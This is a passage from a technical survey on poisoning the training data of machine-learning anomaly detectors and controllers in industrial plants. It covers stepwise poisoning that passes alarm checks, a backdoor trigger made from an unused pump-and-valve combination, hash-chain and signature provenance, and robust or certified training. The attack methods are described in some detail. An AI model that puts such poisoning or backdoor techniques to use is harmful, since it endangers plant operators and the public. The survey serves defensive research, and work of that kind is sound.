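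At 1% contamination, the dataset contains about 2,800 attack rows. The nearest-neighbor detector trains on a random 50,000 rows. If the sampling came after the contamination, about 500 of those would be attack rows, an average of about 14 for each of the 36 attacks. That would be enough to corrupt the detector, which classifies a row as normal if it has just five close neighbors. PCA and the histograms summarize the whole dataset, so 1% of the rows changes them little.

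Choosing the attack rows closest to the average did less harm at low doses, although it severely damaged the neighbor-based detectors at 10%. Adding random noise had little effect, but the noise was only 15% of each signal's usual variation. A constant offset or a coordinated falsification could do more harm.

The test somewhat exaggerates the danger to detectors facing new attacks, because the contaminated detectors were trained on moments from the same attacks they were tested on, with training and test moments sometimes only a second apart. It fairly represents a plant whose historian contains an unnoticed attack that the intruder later repeats.

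The most stable detectors also missed more attacks to begin with. Isolation forest got no worse when attack rows were mixed into its training data, but it missed 42% of the attack samples even when that data was clean. PCA looks like the better compromise, and it trained in 1.5 seconds, compared with 264 for nearest neighbors. It resisted ordinary attack rows but may still be vulnerable to rows designed to mislead it. The Ontario Tech researchers cite earlier work on anomaly detection in which poisoning distorted PCA.

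### Poisoning an autoencoder step by step

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Can't Boil This Frog*. Their simulated attacker controls one sensor and knows everything about the detector, an autoencoder that engineers regularly retrain on new plant data. Only data that raise no alarm may enter the training set, so the attacker has to falsify the sensor's readings in small steps, each close enough to the last to pass, until the detector accepts the intended attack. The attacker must also keep the retrained detector from raising alarms on honest data.

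They tried this with ten sensor attacks from SWaT and could not hide any of them at full size. Many of these attacks set a reading far outside its usual range. For example, one set a tank's level reading to 1.8 on a scale where the readings in training had run from 0 to 1.

Kravchik and Shabtai hid smaller versions of four attacks. Adding two related sensors to the detector's model stopped three of them. The fourth was below the alarm threshold even without poisoning, and halving the threshold exposed it. They concluded that detectors tied to a physical process are harder to poison than image classifiers.

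Two years later, they and two colleagues largely reversed this finding in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022). They tried seven SWaT attacks and were able to hide each one in at least one setting. They had rebuilt the attacks by altering attack-free records, and no alteration exceeded the width of the sensor's normal range. When the autoencoder processed only two time steps at once, hiding an attack took 1 to 11 falsified stretches of data. At 30 steps it took 5 to 39, and they could not hide one attack within the limit of 300 attempts.

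They also tested the method on a running simulation of the Tennessee Eastman chemical plant. Each of four attacks was meant to shut the plant down, and the detector normally caught all of them. After 4 to 11 poisoned stretches of data, three of the attacks raised no alarm, and the fourth raised one only just before the shutdown.

This was hard because the plant's controllers reacted to the falsified readings by moving other valves, which changed other signals. Too much poison could also cause a shutdown before the detector had learned to accept the attack. The researchers had to train two extra models, one to predict the plant's reaction and one to predict shutdowns. Someone who rewrites old records in a historian avoids this problem because the plant no longer reacts to them, but they would still have to make the related signals agree with the false ones.

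The attacker's knowledge of the detector also mattered. In tests on artificial signals, poisoned data made for the autoencoder never hid the attack from a different kind of neural network, although it reduced that network's error on the attack.

### A combination of pumps that never ran

The attackers in those two studies must know in advance what readings their attack will produce. *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Walita, Erba and colleagues, 2023) removes this requirement with a backdoor.

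The researchers used BATADAL, a dataset from a simulated water distribution network. Twelve of its signals show whether a pump or valve is on or off, which allows 4,096 combinations, but only 88 occur in the training data. They put one of the unused combinations into 2% to 20% of the training rows and left the sensor values unchanged. The autoencoder learned to treat rows with this combination as normal. During a later attack, the intruder sends the same combination to the detector, whatever the pumps and valves are really doing.

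A clean autoencoder had a recall of 0.999 on a test set of attack samples. With the strongest version of the backdoor, recall averaged 0.522 over repeated training runs. In the attacker's best results, average recall across all 14 attacks in the dataset fell from 0.58 to 0.19, and the detector missed two attacks completely.

Ordinary testing might not reveal the backdoor. On data without the trigger, accuracy fell only from 0.936 to 0.919. Recall fell more, from 0.597 to 0.465, but an owner would notice the drop only by comparing the detector with a clean one.

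An engineer could find this trigger by listing the combinations of pumps and valves in the dataset and checking them against the control logic. There are fewer than a hundred to check, and even at the lowest dose, the trigger appears in about 960 of the 48,107 training rows as a combination the plant has never used. A trigger in the sensor values would be harder to find this way, but it worked less well: recall was 0.718 in the attacker's best case. Attackers who could manipulate the signals of only one controller also did less damage.

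### Why the results differ

| Study | How the false data enter | What the attacker needs | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* | All at once, with no alarm check | Recorded attack rows | F1 falls by 0 to 0.67, depending on the detector |
| Kravchik and Shabtai | In small steps that raise no alarm | One live sensor and full knowledge of the detector | None of ten full-size attacks hidden |
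| Kravchik and colleagues | In small steps that raise no alarm | One live sensor and full knowledge of the detector | All seven rebuilt attacks hidden in at least one setting |
| Walita and colleagues | All at once, with no alarm check | The training data, and later the live signals | Recall falls by 0.477 |

The alarm check before retraining explains much of the difference. In the Ontario Tech benchmark, attack rows went straight into the training set, although a detector trained on clean data would have flagged most of them. Kravchik and Shabtai's attacker had to get past such a detector. The benchmark is closer to the situation of an engineer who trains a first detector on an old archive and has no earlier detector to check the data with. The two retraining studies are more relevant to a plant that already has a good detector and updates it.

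The size of the attack also matters. A detector that rejects a tank level of 1.8 may still accept a false reading of 0.9, and an attacker can make the tank overflow without reporting an impossible level.

The detectors and measures also differ, so the numbers can't be ranked against each other. All the Kravchik and Walita experiments on plant data used autoencoders, so they provide little evidence about PCA or isolation forests. A fall of 0.477 in recall reflects only missed attacks, whereas a fall in F1 may also come from false alarms. In the retraining studies, an attack counted as hidden only if the detector raised no alarm for it and no false alarms on genuine data.

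### Keeping some of the evidence separate

One remedy is to train the detector on protected data, or on records from commissioning, when engineers test a new plant before handing it over. In the benchmark, the four best detectors scored 0.87 or more when their training data were clean. Protecting only the data used to set the threshold isn't enough. Those data were clean in every run, and the neighbor-based detectors still failed.

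Old records become less useful as the plant changes. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) cites a comparison of two datasets recorded on the same testbed at different times. The signals had drifted so much that a detector trained on the older data was useless, but retraining solved the problem. The first records in a dataset may not be typical either. MathWorks notes that SWaT's normal recording begins with an empty tank and that the system takes about five hours to settle.

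Mass balance checks need no training data, so poisoned records can't change which readings pass. These checks could detect the many SWaT attacks that falsify only a tank's level, but not false readings that are consistent with one another.

Where retraining is necessary, a limit on the share of new data also limits the damage. Suppose a detector flags any level more than $r$ from the average of its training records. A false record just inside this limit pulls the average slightly toward it. If all the new records are false, an attacker can keep moving the average indefinitely. But if new records never exceed a share $q$ of the training set, and the rest come from a protected baseline, the average can't move further than

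$$\frac{q}{1-q}\,r$$

With $r=10$ cm and $q=10\%$, the maximum is 1.1 cm, no matter how often the engineer retrains. The same limit applies to genuine drift, so a plant whose normal level moves by 20 cm will need a new baseline that someone has checked. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) proved bounds for detectors of this kind. Poisoning can work well against an unrestricted detector, but suitable external constraints strictly limit the attacker's gain. Neural networks don't have such a simple bound.

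In experiments on autoencoders, Kravchik and colleagues found that a lower alarm threshold made poisoning harder, and on SWaT they could reduce it from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms. Using longer sequences also made poisoning harder, and lowered the F1 score only from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831. They then combined a short-sequence detector with a long-sequence one, so an attack had to evade both. On artificial signals, hiding an attack half as large as the normal range took 8 poisoned stretches against the short-sequence detector alone, 5 against the long-sequence detector alone, and 62 against the pair.

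Engineers can also use training methods that give extreme records less influence. *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data*, a comparison on four public equipment-health datasets, found that techniques for contaminated training data can improve detection. But Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee warn in *On the Role of Re-Descending M-estimators in Resilient Anomaly Detection* that some robust methods overcompensate and raise more false alarms when the training data are clean. An owner who doesn't know whether the archive is contaminated should therefore test such a method on clean data too.

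## What can data provenance prove?

Filters and detectors check whether a record looks right, and careful falsifications do. Provenance is evidence of where a record came from, who handled it and whether it has changed. Cryptography can supply much of this evidence. It can show that a tank level in today's training set is the number the historian stored in March, whether or not that number looks plausible, but it can't show that the tank was really at that level.

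### A chain of three records

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short number, its fingerprint. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single digit almost always gives a different one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also covers the one before it:

$$h_i=H(r_i,\,h_{i-1})$$

Here $r_i$ is the $i$-th record, $h_i$ its fingerprint and $H$ the hash function. A common choice is SHA-256, whose fingerprints are 256 bits long. A toy function is easier to follow: add the reading to the previous fingerprint, square the sum, and take the remainder after dividing by 997. The chain starts from zero. Suppose the historian stores three level readings, and someone later changes the second from 504 to 540 mm:

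| Record | Original reading | Stored fingerprint | Reading after the change | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 750 | 500 | 750 |
| 2 | 504 | 247 | 540 | 107 |
| 3 | 509 | 255 | 509 | 596 |

If the intruder changes only the reading, the second record no longer matches its stored fingerprint of 247. Replacing 247 with 107 moves the mismatch to the third record. If the intruder also replaces 255 with 596, the chain is consistent again, and only someone who kept the original 255 elsewhere can detect the change.

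The toy function is easy to cheat. Changing the third reading to 649 as well would bring the last fingerprint back to 255. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

*IoT Notary* (2019), a design for sensors in smart buildings, divides the readings into chunks and builds a chain within each. Its fingerprints cover the sensor's identity and the time as well as the reading. A plant should include both in its own fingerprints, because otherwise someone could move a genuine reading to another tag or another day without breaking the chain.

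### Signatures and trusted time stamps

A digital signature protects the last fingerprint. According to CISA's *Post Quantum Considerations for Operational Technology* (2024), the signer has two related keys, one private and one public. The plant uses the private key to compute a signature for 255, and anyone with the public key can check it. An intruder who rewrites the chain ends up with 596 and can't produce a valid signature for that number without the private key. Because 255 depends on every earlier record, one signature covers all three.

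The plant now needs to protect the private key instead of the records. If the key is stored on the historian server, an intruder who takes over that server can also sign 596. The administrator who can edit the database shouldn't have the key either.

A signature also doesn't prove when someone made it. The key's owner could rewrite last year's records today and sign them with last year's date. A trusted time stamp prevents this. An outside service receives the records' fingerprint, adds the current time and signs both with its own key. The readings stay private because the plant sends only the fingerprint.

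A timestamp proves that the records existed by the stamped time, but not that they existed any earlier. If a plant sends one fingerprint of its records each midnight, an insider has up to a day to change them before they are stamped. Hourly stamps cut this to an hour.

*An online algorithm for generating fractal hash chains* applies timed hash chains to digital evidence, using small tamper-resistant devices. The 2007 paper assumes that whoever starts the capture is trustworthy. A plant has to make the same assumption, because a hash chain can reveal later changes to a record but not whether the record was false when it was first captured.

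### Where should signing begin?

A signature can expose only changes made after signing. A plant could sign each reading at the transmitter or at a gateway, a separate device that collects readings from older equipment. It could also sign the data when the historian stores it or when an analyst finishes an export. The table lists these choices against the four places where a record can become false.

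| Signing begins at | False at collection | Changed in the historian | Changed during export | False when typed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensor** | Exposes changes after the sensor, but not a false calibration | Exposed | Exposed if someone compares the export with the signed readings | Not exposed |
| **Gateway** | Exposes changes after the gateway only | Exposed | Exposed by the same comparison | Not exposed |
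| **Historian** | Not exposed | Exposed if made after signing | Exposed by the same comparison | Not exposed |
| **Export** | Not exposed | Not exposed | Exposes only changes to the finished file | Not exposed |

Signing data at the sensor covers more of its path than signing it later, but it would not have stopped the fraud at the Berkshire power plant, where the emissions monitors would have signed readings that an offset had made falsely low. A signed log of changes to the monitors' settings would have helped more, because it would have shown someone removing the offset before each summer audit and restoring it afterwards.

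An intruder who reprograms a controller has the same advantage as the Berkshire employees, because a controller that signs its own data will sign whatever the new program produces. Someone on the network could also record genuine signed readings and resend them later. The signature can expose this only if it covers a timestamp or sequence number.

An operator could sign typed entries with a personal key. The signature would show whose key signed the entry and whether anyone altered it later, but not whether the operator walked the round. At Seabrook, that evidence came from the door records, which the operator hadn't written.

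The export needs a different check because cleaning changes values on purpose. In the earlier example, someone altered one number in a script, which shifted every temperature in the training set. If the finished file were then signed, the signature would verify even though the temperatures were wrong. But an auditor could run a trusted copy of the script on the signed historian data and compare the result's fingerprint with the training set's. This works only if the plant has kept the raw data and the script, and if the script gives exactly the same output every time.

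### Old devices, compressed values and late entries

Many plants can't sign data at the sensor. Most networks in operational technology (OT, the computers and devices that run physical equipment) have neither authentication nor encryption, according to CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*. CISA and its partner agencies think signing is usually more important than encryption in OT. Some newer protocols support signing, but owners often leave it off so that equipment is easier to connect. The agencies recommend gateways for devices that can't sign.

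Operators also have reasons to hesitate. CISA interviewed plant owners and operators in five sectors, as Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports. Upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the component itself. Some operators feared that signing would break a 3-millisecond limit on certain protection messages. Others worried that devices would drop safety messages once a certificate expired. (A certificate ties a public key to its owner.)

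These two fears matter less for training data. A gateway can sign a copy of an hour's readings in one batch without delaying live messages, and an expired certificate need not stop the plant. A trusted time stamp shows that the gateway signed the records before its certificate expired.

A plant that uses secure protocols doesn't necessarily have a signed archive, because the receiving server typically checks each message and then stores only the value. Even if the server kept the check code, the code often wouldn't prove to an outsider where the value came from. Many protocols compute it with a secret key that both ends share during the connection, so the receiver could have produced it.

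Compression can make a hash chain impossible to check. Suppose a transmitter sends one reading a second, a gateway chains the readings, and the historian later discards all but one an hour. Nobody can recalculate the chain without the missing readings, and keeping a 32-byte fingerprint for each of them would take more space than keeping the readings themselves. A hash tree avoids this problem. The gateway hashes the fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one fingerprint remains, which it signs. To check one reading out of 3,600, an auditor then needs only about 12 other fingerprints, or 384 bytes.

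Signatures let an auditor verify only the readings that remain. Someone with access to the historian could delete the few readings that show a level rising and leave genuine ones on either side. Every remaining reading would have a valid signature, and interpolation would fill the gap with a straight line. The auditor could detect the deletion only if the historian had also signed the complete list of points it kept. Interpolated values have no signatures, so the exporter should mark them as calculated.

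Engineers have good reasons to change records. If they find in June that a flow meter has read 2% low since March, they may want to correct three months of data. A hash check can't distinguish an honest overwrite from a dishonest one. The historian should therefore keep the original value and add the correction as a new entry, with a reason and the engineer's signature. The training script then has to specify which version it uses. A signed correction may still be false, but it is linked to a named engineer.

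A laboratory result for a 10:00 sample may not reach the historian until noon, and a gateway may hold readings for six hours during a network fault. The historian should therefore store both the time of measurement and the time of arrival, although a time stamp can prove only the time of arrival. A two-hour delay is normal for a laboratory result, but an entry that arrives today with a measurement time from last March needs an explanation.

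The existing archive is a harder problem because signing it today would preserve any false records already in it. The plant could compare it with old backups, if it has any that the same people couldn't have altered. Otherwise it has to collect new, signed data. The data-center team trained on 20 months of records, so replacing them would take another 20 months. A plant that starts up twice a year would need ten years to collect 20 signed start-ups.

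### What can unprotected records guarantee?

Most plants will therefore have a mixture of protected and unprotected records for a long time. Shinohara and colleagues asked what a designer can guarantee from such a mixture. They had already shown that no test of the dataset alone is certain to detect poisoning. In their model, the recorded control actions and some of the outputs are in protected storage, and an attacker can replace the other outputs with anything.

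Their Proposition 2 concerns the set of plants that could have produced the records. With $\mathbf D$ for the whole dataset, $\mathbf D_S$ for its protected part and $\Sigma$ for the set of linear plants consistent with the data,

$$\Sigma(\mathbf D)=\Sigma(\mathbf D_S)$$

The unprotected records don't rule out any plant that fits the protected ones. Suppose such a plant should have produced a temperature of 90 °C at some moment, but an unprotected record shows 60 °C. The plant is still possible, because an attacker could have subtracted 30 °C from the reading. Tampering could explain every other mismatch too.

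Proposition 3 draws the consequence for design. Suppose the designer wants the best possible result in the worst case, over all tampering and all plants consistent with the data. Then

$$\min_{\text{designs from all data}}\;\max_{\text{tampering, plant}}\text{loss}\;=\;\min_{\text{designs from protected data}}\;\max_{\text{plant}}\text{loss}$$

A designer who wants a guarantee and can't put any limit on the tampering loses nothing by ignoring the unprotected records. If tampering is unlikely, or if the attacker can make only small changes, those records still narrow down how the plant probably behaves.

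Proposition 4 applies the argument to safety limits. Suppose a reactor's pressure must stay below 10 bar, and the stored pressures are unprotected. A designer calculates from the file that the pressure should now be 6 bar. A protected temperature reads 5 degrees above its target. At a second hypothetical plant, the pressure reading is higher than at the first by 1 bar for every degree above target, so it would be 11 bar. The protected records fit both plants equally well, and an attacker at the second could have subtracted the difference from the stored pressures, leaving the same file.

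The proposition means only that the stored data can't rule out the real plant breaking its limit. A live pressure gauge would show the true value if nobody had tampered with it, but a predictive controller plans several steps ahead, using a relation derived from the stored records to predict pressure.

Shinohara and colleagues derive from this a design rule that every output with a hard safety limit should go in protected storage. If 20 of a plant's 500 tags have such limits, the owner can start with those 20. The next tags to protect are probably those needed to work out the plant's full state and those that no mass balance can check. The control actions also need protection, because the propositions assume they are protected.

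The rule is about storage. A pressure transmitter with a false calibration will fill a perfectly protected archive with false pressures.

### Rebuilding the doubtful records

The same paper describes Secure DeePC, the controller mentioned earlier that starts with only protected records and rebuilds the doubtful ones from live measurements. In its first phase, it ignores limits on the unprotected outputs and adds small random changes to its control actions so that the live data vary enough to learn from.

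The relation it then uses for the rebuilding is linear:

$$y_U(k)=F\,\zeta(k)$$

Here $y_U(k)$ holds the outputs whose stored records are doubtful, and $\zeta(k)$ holds the control actions and protected outputs of the last $T_p$ steps. The controller fits the matrix $F$ to live measurements and then applies it to the old records. For example, suppose the live data show that a tank's level in centimeters is always four times its outflow in cubic meters per hour. If an old record has a protected outflow of 20 and a doubtful level of 60, the level must have been 80. The controller replaces the doubtful values this way and resumes controlling all outputs within their limits. It drops the first $T_p$ records because they have too little history before them.

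Shinohara and colleagues tried this on their simulated pendulum on a cart. Records of the cart's position and the pendulum's angle were protected, but records of the cart's velocity were not. The ordinary controller had diverged, while one that used only protected records followed its targets well but broke the velocity limit at around 5 and 15 seconds. Secure DeePC broke the limit slightly at the start, then rebuilt the records and kept to all limits. The test scenario violates the design rule, because the velocity has a safety limit and its records are unprotected. Following the rule would have let the controller enforce the limit from the beginning.

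The risky first phase could last much longer in a real plant than it does for the pendulum. With $m$ control actions, $2(m+1)T_p-1$ steps are enough to collect the live data, where $T_p$ must be at least the number of states in the plant. For the pendulum, this is 39 steps, or about four seconds. For a plant with 20 control actions, 50 states and one step every five minutes, the formula gives 2,099 steps, or just over a week without enforced limits on the unprotected outputs.

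The method also requires accurate live measurements, a linear plant that hasn't changed since the old records, and protected outputs that reveal the plant's full state. A miscalibrated sensor would corrupt both the live data and the reconstruction. Random forces of at most 0.0001 newtons were enough in the simulation because it had no noise. The controller could apply up to 5 newtons. Measurement noise in a real plant would mask the effects of such small forces. Shinohara and colleagues acknowledge that exact reconstruction generally fails with noise and leave that case to future work.

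### What do governments recommend?

In *AI Data Security* (NSA, May 2025), agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK recommend signing the original training data and having anyone who revises it sign the revision. They also recommend keeping a signed, append-only ledger of changes, so that no single party can alter data undetected, and storing each updated value as a new entry. The developer should check the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, the agencies advise stopping the run and auditing the whole database.

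They recommend signature methods that would withstand a quantum computer. This matters for historians because engineers may train on records many years after signing them, and the signatures would no longer protect the records if someone had broken the scheme by then.

Much of the document deals with data collected from the web, and some of its advice is less suited to plants. The agencies suggest that slow changes in a model's performance probably come from natural drift, while abrupt ones point to an attack. But Kravchik and his co-workers hid attacks on plant detectors by shifting the readings in small steps.

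CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) followed in December, with agencies from Canada, Germany and the Netherlands among the new partners. It is written for plants and says owners should know where their training data are stored, keep them under their own control and decide who may modify them. Owners should also find out how AI vendors use the data, and protect the data against deliberate and accidental poisoning. The agencies prefer that the plant push data out to the AI system, so that the system needs no permanent connection into the plant. This makes it harder for an intruder at the AI vendor to reach the historian, but it doesn't protect the exported copy.

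The voluntary December guidance refers readers to the May document for details of data security. The agencies also note that current AI standards mostly address office computing, so a plant owner has few standards to certify against.

A March 2026 revision of broader guidance on AI supply chains added advice on quarantining and testing data before use, and on testing whether models behave as expected, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). Quarantine would suit exports from outside suppliers, since someone could compare each file with the historian before adding it to the training set.

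Adoption seems to be far behind these recommendations. Searches found no public account of a plant that signs the records it uses to train controllers, although a plant could do so without announcing it. CISA said in February 2026, as quoted by MeriTalk, that secure versions of industrial protocols have existed for more than two decades without wide adoption. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) describes attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices had default passwords or none, and utilities in that position should fix this before adding hash chains.

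### Finding the affected controllers

After someone finds a false record, provenance also helps the owner work out which controllers were trained on it. A lineage record lists what went into each controller: the fingerprint of the data export, the tags and dates the export covers, the version of the script, the training settings and any earlier controller that training started from. The May 2025 guidance recommends tracking training data across such lineages. The December guidance recommends an inventory of AI components and of everything that relies on them.

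Suppose a plant discovers in November that someone falsified a tank level from March 3 to March 10. Its lineage records might show:

| Item | Built from | Affected? |
|---|---|---|
| Controller A | Records from January to June | Yes |
| Controller B | Records from July to October | No |
| Controller C | Controller A, with further training on records from July to October | Yes, through A |
| Anomaly detector | Records from January to June | Yes |

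Controllers B and C trained on the same recent data, none of which is false, so a search by date alone would clear both. Controller C is suspect only because it began as a copy of A, and in the *BAFFLE* experiments, further training on clean data did little to remove a backdoor.

The owner can switch A and C back to conventional control while engineers retrain them. Restoring last month's backup of A wouldn't help, because A has had the fault since it was trained. The engineers need a version from before March or a new one.

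Engineers also can't just delete the suspect week from the old training set, because interpolation may have spread a false value into neighboring rows. The data-center team set its reward weights from averages over the entire dataset, so in a system like theirs, one false week would slightly change the reward in every row. A safer approach is to correct the historian, run the whole export again, train a new controller from scratch with the old settings, and compare it with the original. If the fault disappears, the false records probably caused it, but training runs can differ by chance, so a few runs on each dataset would be better evidence.

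All this requires the original export, which takes little storage space. At eight bytes per value, the data-center team's larger dataset would take up about 156 megabytes.

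## Can a controller be trained safely on records that may be partly false?

Engineers who can't verify a plant's old archive may still want to train a controller on it. Researchers have tried giving suspect records less weight, using learning methods that tolerate some false data, and proving that a given number of false records can't change a controller's decision. They tested nearly all of this on simulated robots and video games, so the results are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting a plant's losses.

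### Giving suspect records less weight

Ordinary behavior cloning counts every record equally. In the earlier example of 20 start-ups, two false valve positions of 80% raised the cloned controller's opening from 40% to 44%. If each false run counted only a tenth as much as an honest one, the opening would be

$$\frac{18\times40+0.1\times2\times80}{18+0.1\times2}\approx40.4\%$$

The hard part is finding the weights. Pandian and Baheri start from a small set of runs that engineers have checked, for example from commissioning. They train a classifier to tell the checked runs from the main archive. If the classifier gives a run a probability $d$ of belonging to the checked set, the run's weight is

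$$w=\frac{d}{1-d}\quad\text{limited to between 0.001 and 2}$$

A run that the classifier can't assign to either class has $d=0.5$ and a weight of 1. A run with $d=0.09$ has a weight of about 0.1. The checked runs only set the weights, and the controller learns from the weighted archive.

In tests on simulated robots, weighted cloning kept more than 80% of its performance on clean data with up to 60% of runs corrupted, while ordinary cloning kept about half. With a little noise in the states, weighted cloning did 3 to 7% worse than the best alternative on two of the four robots. The checked set was as large as a fifth of the expert runs, which would be hard for a plant that starts up only twice a year to match.

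The results at the highest corruption levels are hard to believe. When every run in the archive had noisy actions, weighted cloning still scored above 10,000 on one robot, compared with about 2,500 for ordinary cloning. There were no clean runs to favor, and the paper doesn't explain where the advantage came from. Its proof that the error doesn't depend on the corrupted share, $\alpha$, requires a weight limit of at least $1/(1-\alpha)$. A limit of 2 meets this requirement only when $\alpha$ is at most 50%.

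The classifier scores each run by how closely it resembles the checked ones. It would therefore give a low weight to a run in which an operator responded well to an upset not seen during commissioning, and a high weight to a false run that looked like a commissioning run.

*Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no checked set. It weights each record by how well the outcome fits the action. A separate network receives the situation and the action, and has to pick the real outcome from a pool that also contains outcomes from other records. The record's weight can rise to 4 if the network finds the real outcome easily, and can fall to 0.25 if it can't. The most trusted record counts at most 16 times as much as the least trusted, and no record drops out completely.

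They corrupted robot demonstrations in three ways at once, adding noise to the actions in 30% of runs, cutting 25% of runs short and attaching wrong instructions to 20%. On a set of simulated kitchen tasks, the success rate fell from 54.2% to 36.4% with ordinary training and from 55.6% to 45.8% with the weights. On an easier set of tasks, it fell from 98.3% to 85.4% with ordinary training and from 97.8% to 91.0% with the weights. On clean data, the weights lowered the success rate by at most half a percentage point.

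This approach should work well against someone who changes a recorded valve position but not the level recorded after it, because the outcome no longer fits the action. It would help little during steady operation, where all outcomes look alike and the weights stay near 1. It also gives more weight to records with distinctive outcomes, which might include a carefully fabricated one. The tests included only random mistakes, so they don't show how well it would work against an attacker.

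### Repairing records and choosing a tolerant learner

Deleting suspect records is simpler than weighting them, but it leaves gaps. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ADG*, found that removing exactly the corrupted records didn't fully restore the performance of several learning methods, particularly when the dataset was small. Methods that learn from whole sequences failed when the sequences were incomplete.

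One method instead repairs the records using diffusion models, neural networks that learn to remove noise from data. One model flags the records that look noisy, and a second, trained on the rest, replaces the flagged records with estimates. Secure DeePC, described earlier, rebuilds doubtful records from live measurements, but this method uses only the dataset.

The table shows average scores over 12 simulated robot tasks with errors in 30% of the recorded states. A score of 100 matches an expert's performance. Half of the tasks used only 1% or 10% of the available data, which partly explains the low scores. A program generated the deliberate errors by searching for changes that would make the states look less valuable.

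| Learning method | Random errors | Random errors, repaired | Deliberate errors | Deliberate errors, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 10.6 | 15.4 | 12.2 | 14.0 |
| IQL | 24.9 | 37.4 | 32.2 | 37.9 |
| RIQL (robust version of IQL) | 24.7 | 40.2 | 31.1 | 39.4 |
| Decision transformer | 45.0 | 58.3 | 46.2 | 60.4 |
| Robust decision transformer | 51.9 | 57.8 | 51.3 | 57.6 |

A decision transformer predicts the next action from the preceding sequence of states, actions and rewards. Its robust version did better on unrepaired data, and much better (51.8 against 32.7) when random errors affected states, actions and rewards together. RIQL did no better than plain IQL on false states until someone repaired the data, so a method described as robust may not withstand every kind of error.

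Four of the five methods scored higher with the deliberate errors than with random ones, which suggests that the attack was weak. Zhou and colleagues eliminated most of CQL's reward by altering only 1% of the records, so the table is better evidence about faulty sensors than about a competent attacker. In a plant, repairing the records could also do harm, because a model trained mostly on steady operation might change accurate records of a rare start-up to look more ordinary.

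Which learning method works best can also depend on how much of the data is false. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) replaced 20%, 30% or 40% of recorded actions with random ones in two simulated tasks. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, the paper's own method scored best at every level. On a maze task, an older method called ReBRAC did better at 20% and 30% but fell behind at 40%. A plant owner seldom knows how much of the data is false, so they usually can't choose a method on that basis.

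Theorists have asked how fast the loss must grow with the corrupted share. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, allow an attacker to rewrite a share $p$ of the trajectories in any way. They assume that rewards and state changes are linear in a set of features, and that the records cover what a good policy would do. Apart from constants and slowly growing factors, the corruption then costs at most

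$$H^3\sqrt{s\,\kappa\,p}$$

$H$ is the number of steps in a run, $s$ is the number of features that matter, and $\kappa$ is larger when the records cover the good policy less well. The limit grows with the square root of the corrupted share, so raising that share from 1% to 4% only doubles the limit, and the first 1% adds as much as the next 3%.

The limit is also far too loose to certify a controller. If a start-up has 200 steps with a reward of at most 1 each, the worst possible loss is 200. With $s=\kappa=1$ and 1% of trajectories corrupted, the formula gives a limit of 800,000. The method that achieves the square-root limit is too slow to compute in general, and the faster version has a weaker guarantee.

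### Fifty policies and a vote

A certificate is a proof that a result will stay the same as long as no more than a stated number of records are false, whatever those records contain. In *COPA*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) developed the first such certificates that an owner can compute for offline reinforcement learning. They sort the trajectories into groups, say 50, using a fixed rule that depends only on the trajectory itself, and train one policy on each group. At every step, the policies vote and the controller takes the most popular action.

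A planted trajectory lands in one group, so it can change only one policy. Suppose 35 policies vote to open a valve and 15 vote to keep it closed. In the worst case, every planted trajectory moves one vote to the other side:

| Planted trajectories | Votes to open | Votes to keep closed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 15 | Open |
| 9 | 26 | 24 | Open |
| 10 | 25 | 25 | Tie |
| 11 | 24 | 26 | Closed |

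Nine false trajectories can't change the action. Ten can produce a tie, and a rule fixed in advance then decides. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the two leading actions, the number of changes the vote can always absorb is

$$K=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where $t$ is 1 if ties go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. The reasoning also works backward. If the archive already contains up to nine planted trajectories and the vote is still 35 to 15, training without them would have led to the same action.

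Altering an existing trajectory counts as two changes because the new version may fall into a different group, which removes it from one policy's training data and adds it to another's. The 35–15 vote therefore covers only four altered trajectories. A plant could avoid the double counting by grouping its records by date, since a day with altered readings would stay in the same group unless the intruder could also change the date.

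With 50 policies, even a unanimous vote can withstand at most 25 changes, however large the dataset. Wu and colleagues had 121,892 trajectories of Freeway, a video game about crossing a busy road, and could certify the vote against changes to at most about 0.02% of them. Using more policies raises the limit but leaves each policy less data to learn from.

Splitting the data can also hurt performance when nothing is false. They compared ordinary training with a vote of 50 policies, and with a version that adds up the votes from the last four steps:

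| Task | Reward, ordinary training | Reward, 50 policies | Reward, 50 policies over four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Breakout (ball and paddle) | 97.6 | 60.3 | 15.0 |
| Highway driving | 28.9 | 29.1 | 13.4 |

(The Breakout scores varied widely between runs, so the loss there is uncertain.)

Adding up recent votes widens the margin when the right action seldom changes, as in Freeway, but it makes the controller slow to react. A large tank in steady operation may resemble Freeway. A plant during an upset would be more like the driving task, where adding up votes cut the reward by more than half.

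### Noise in place of a vote

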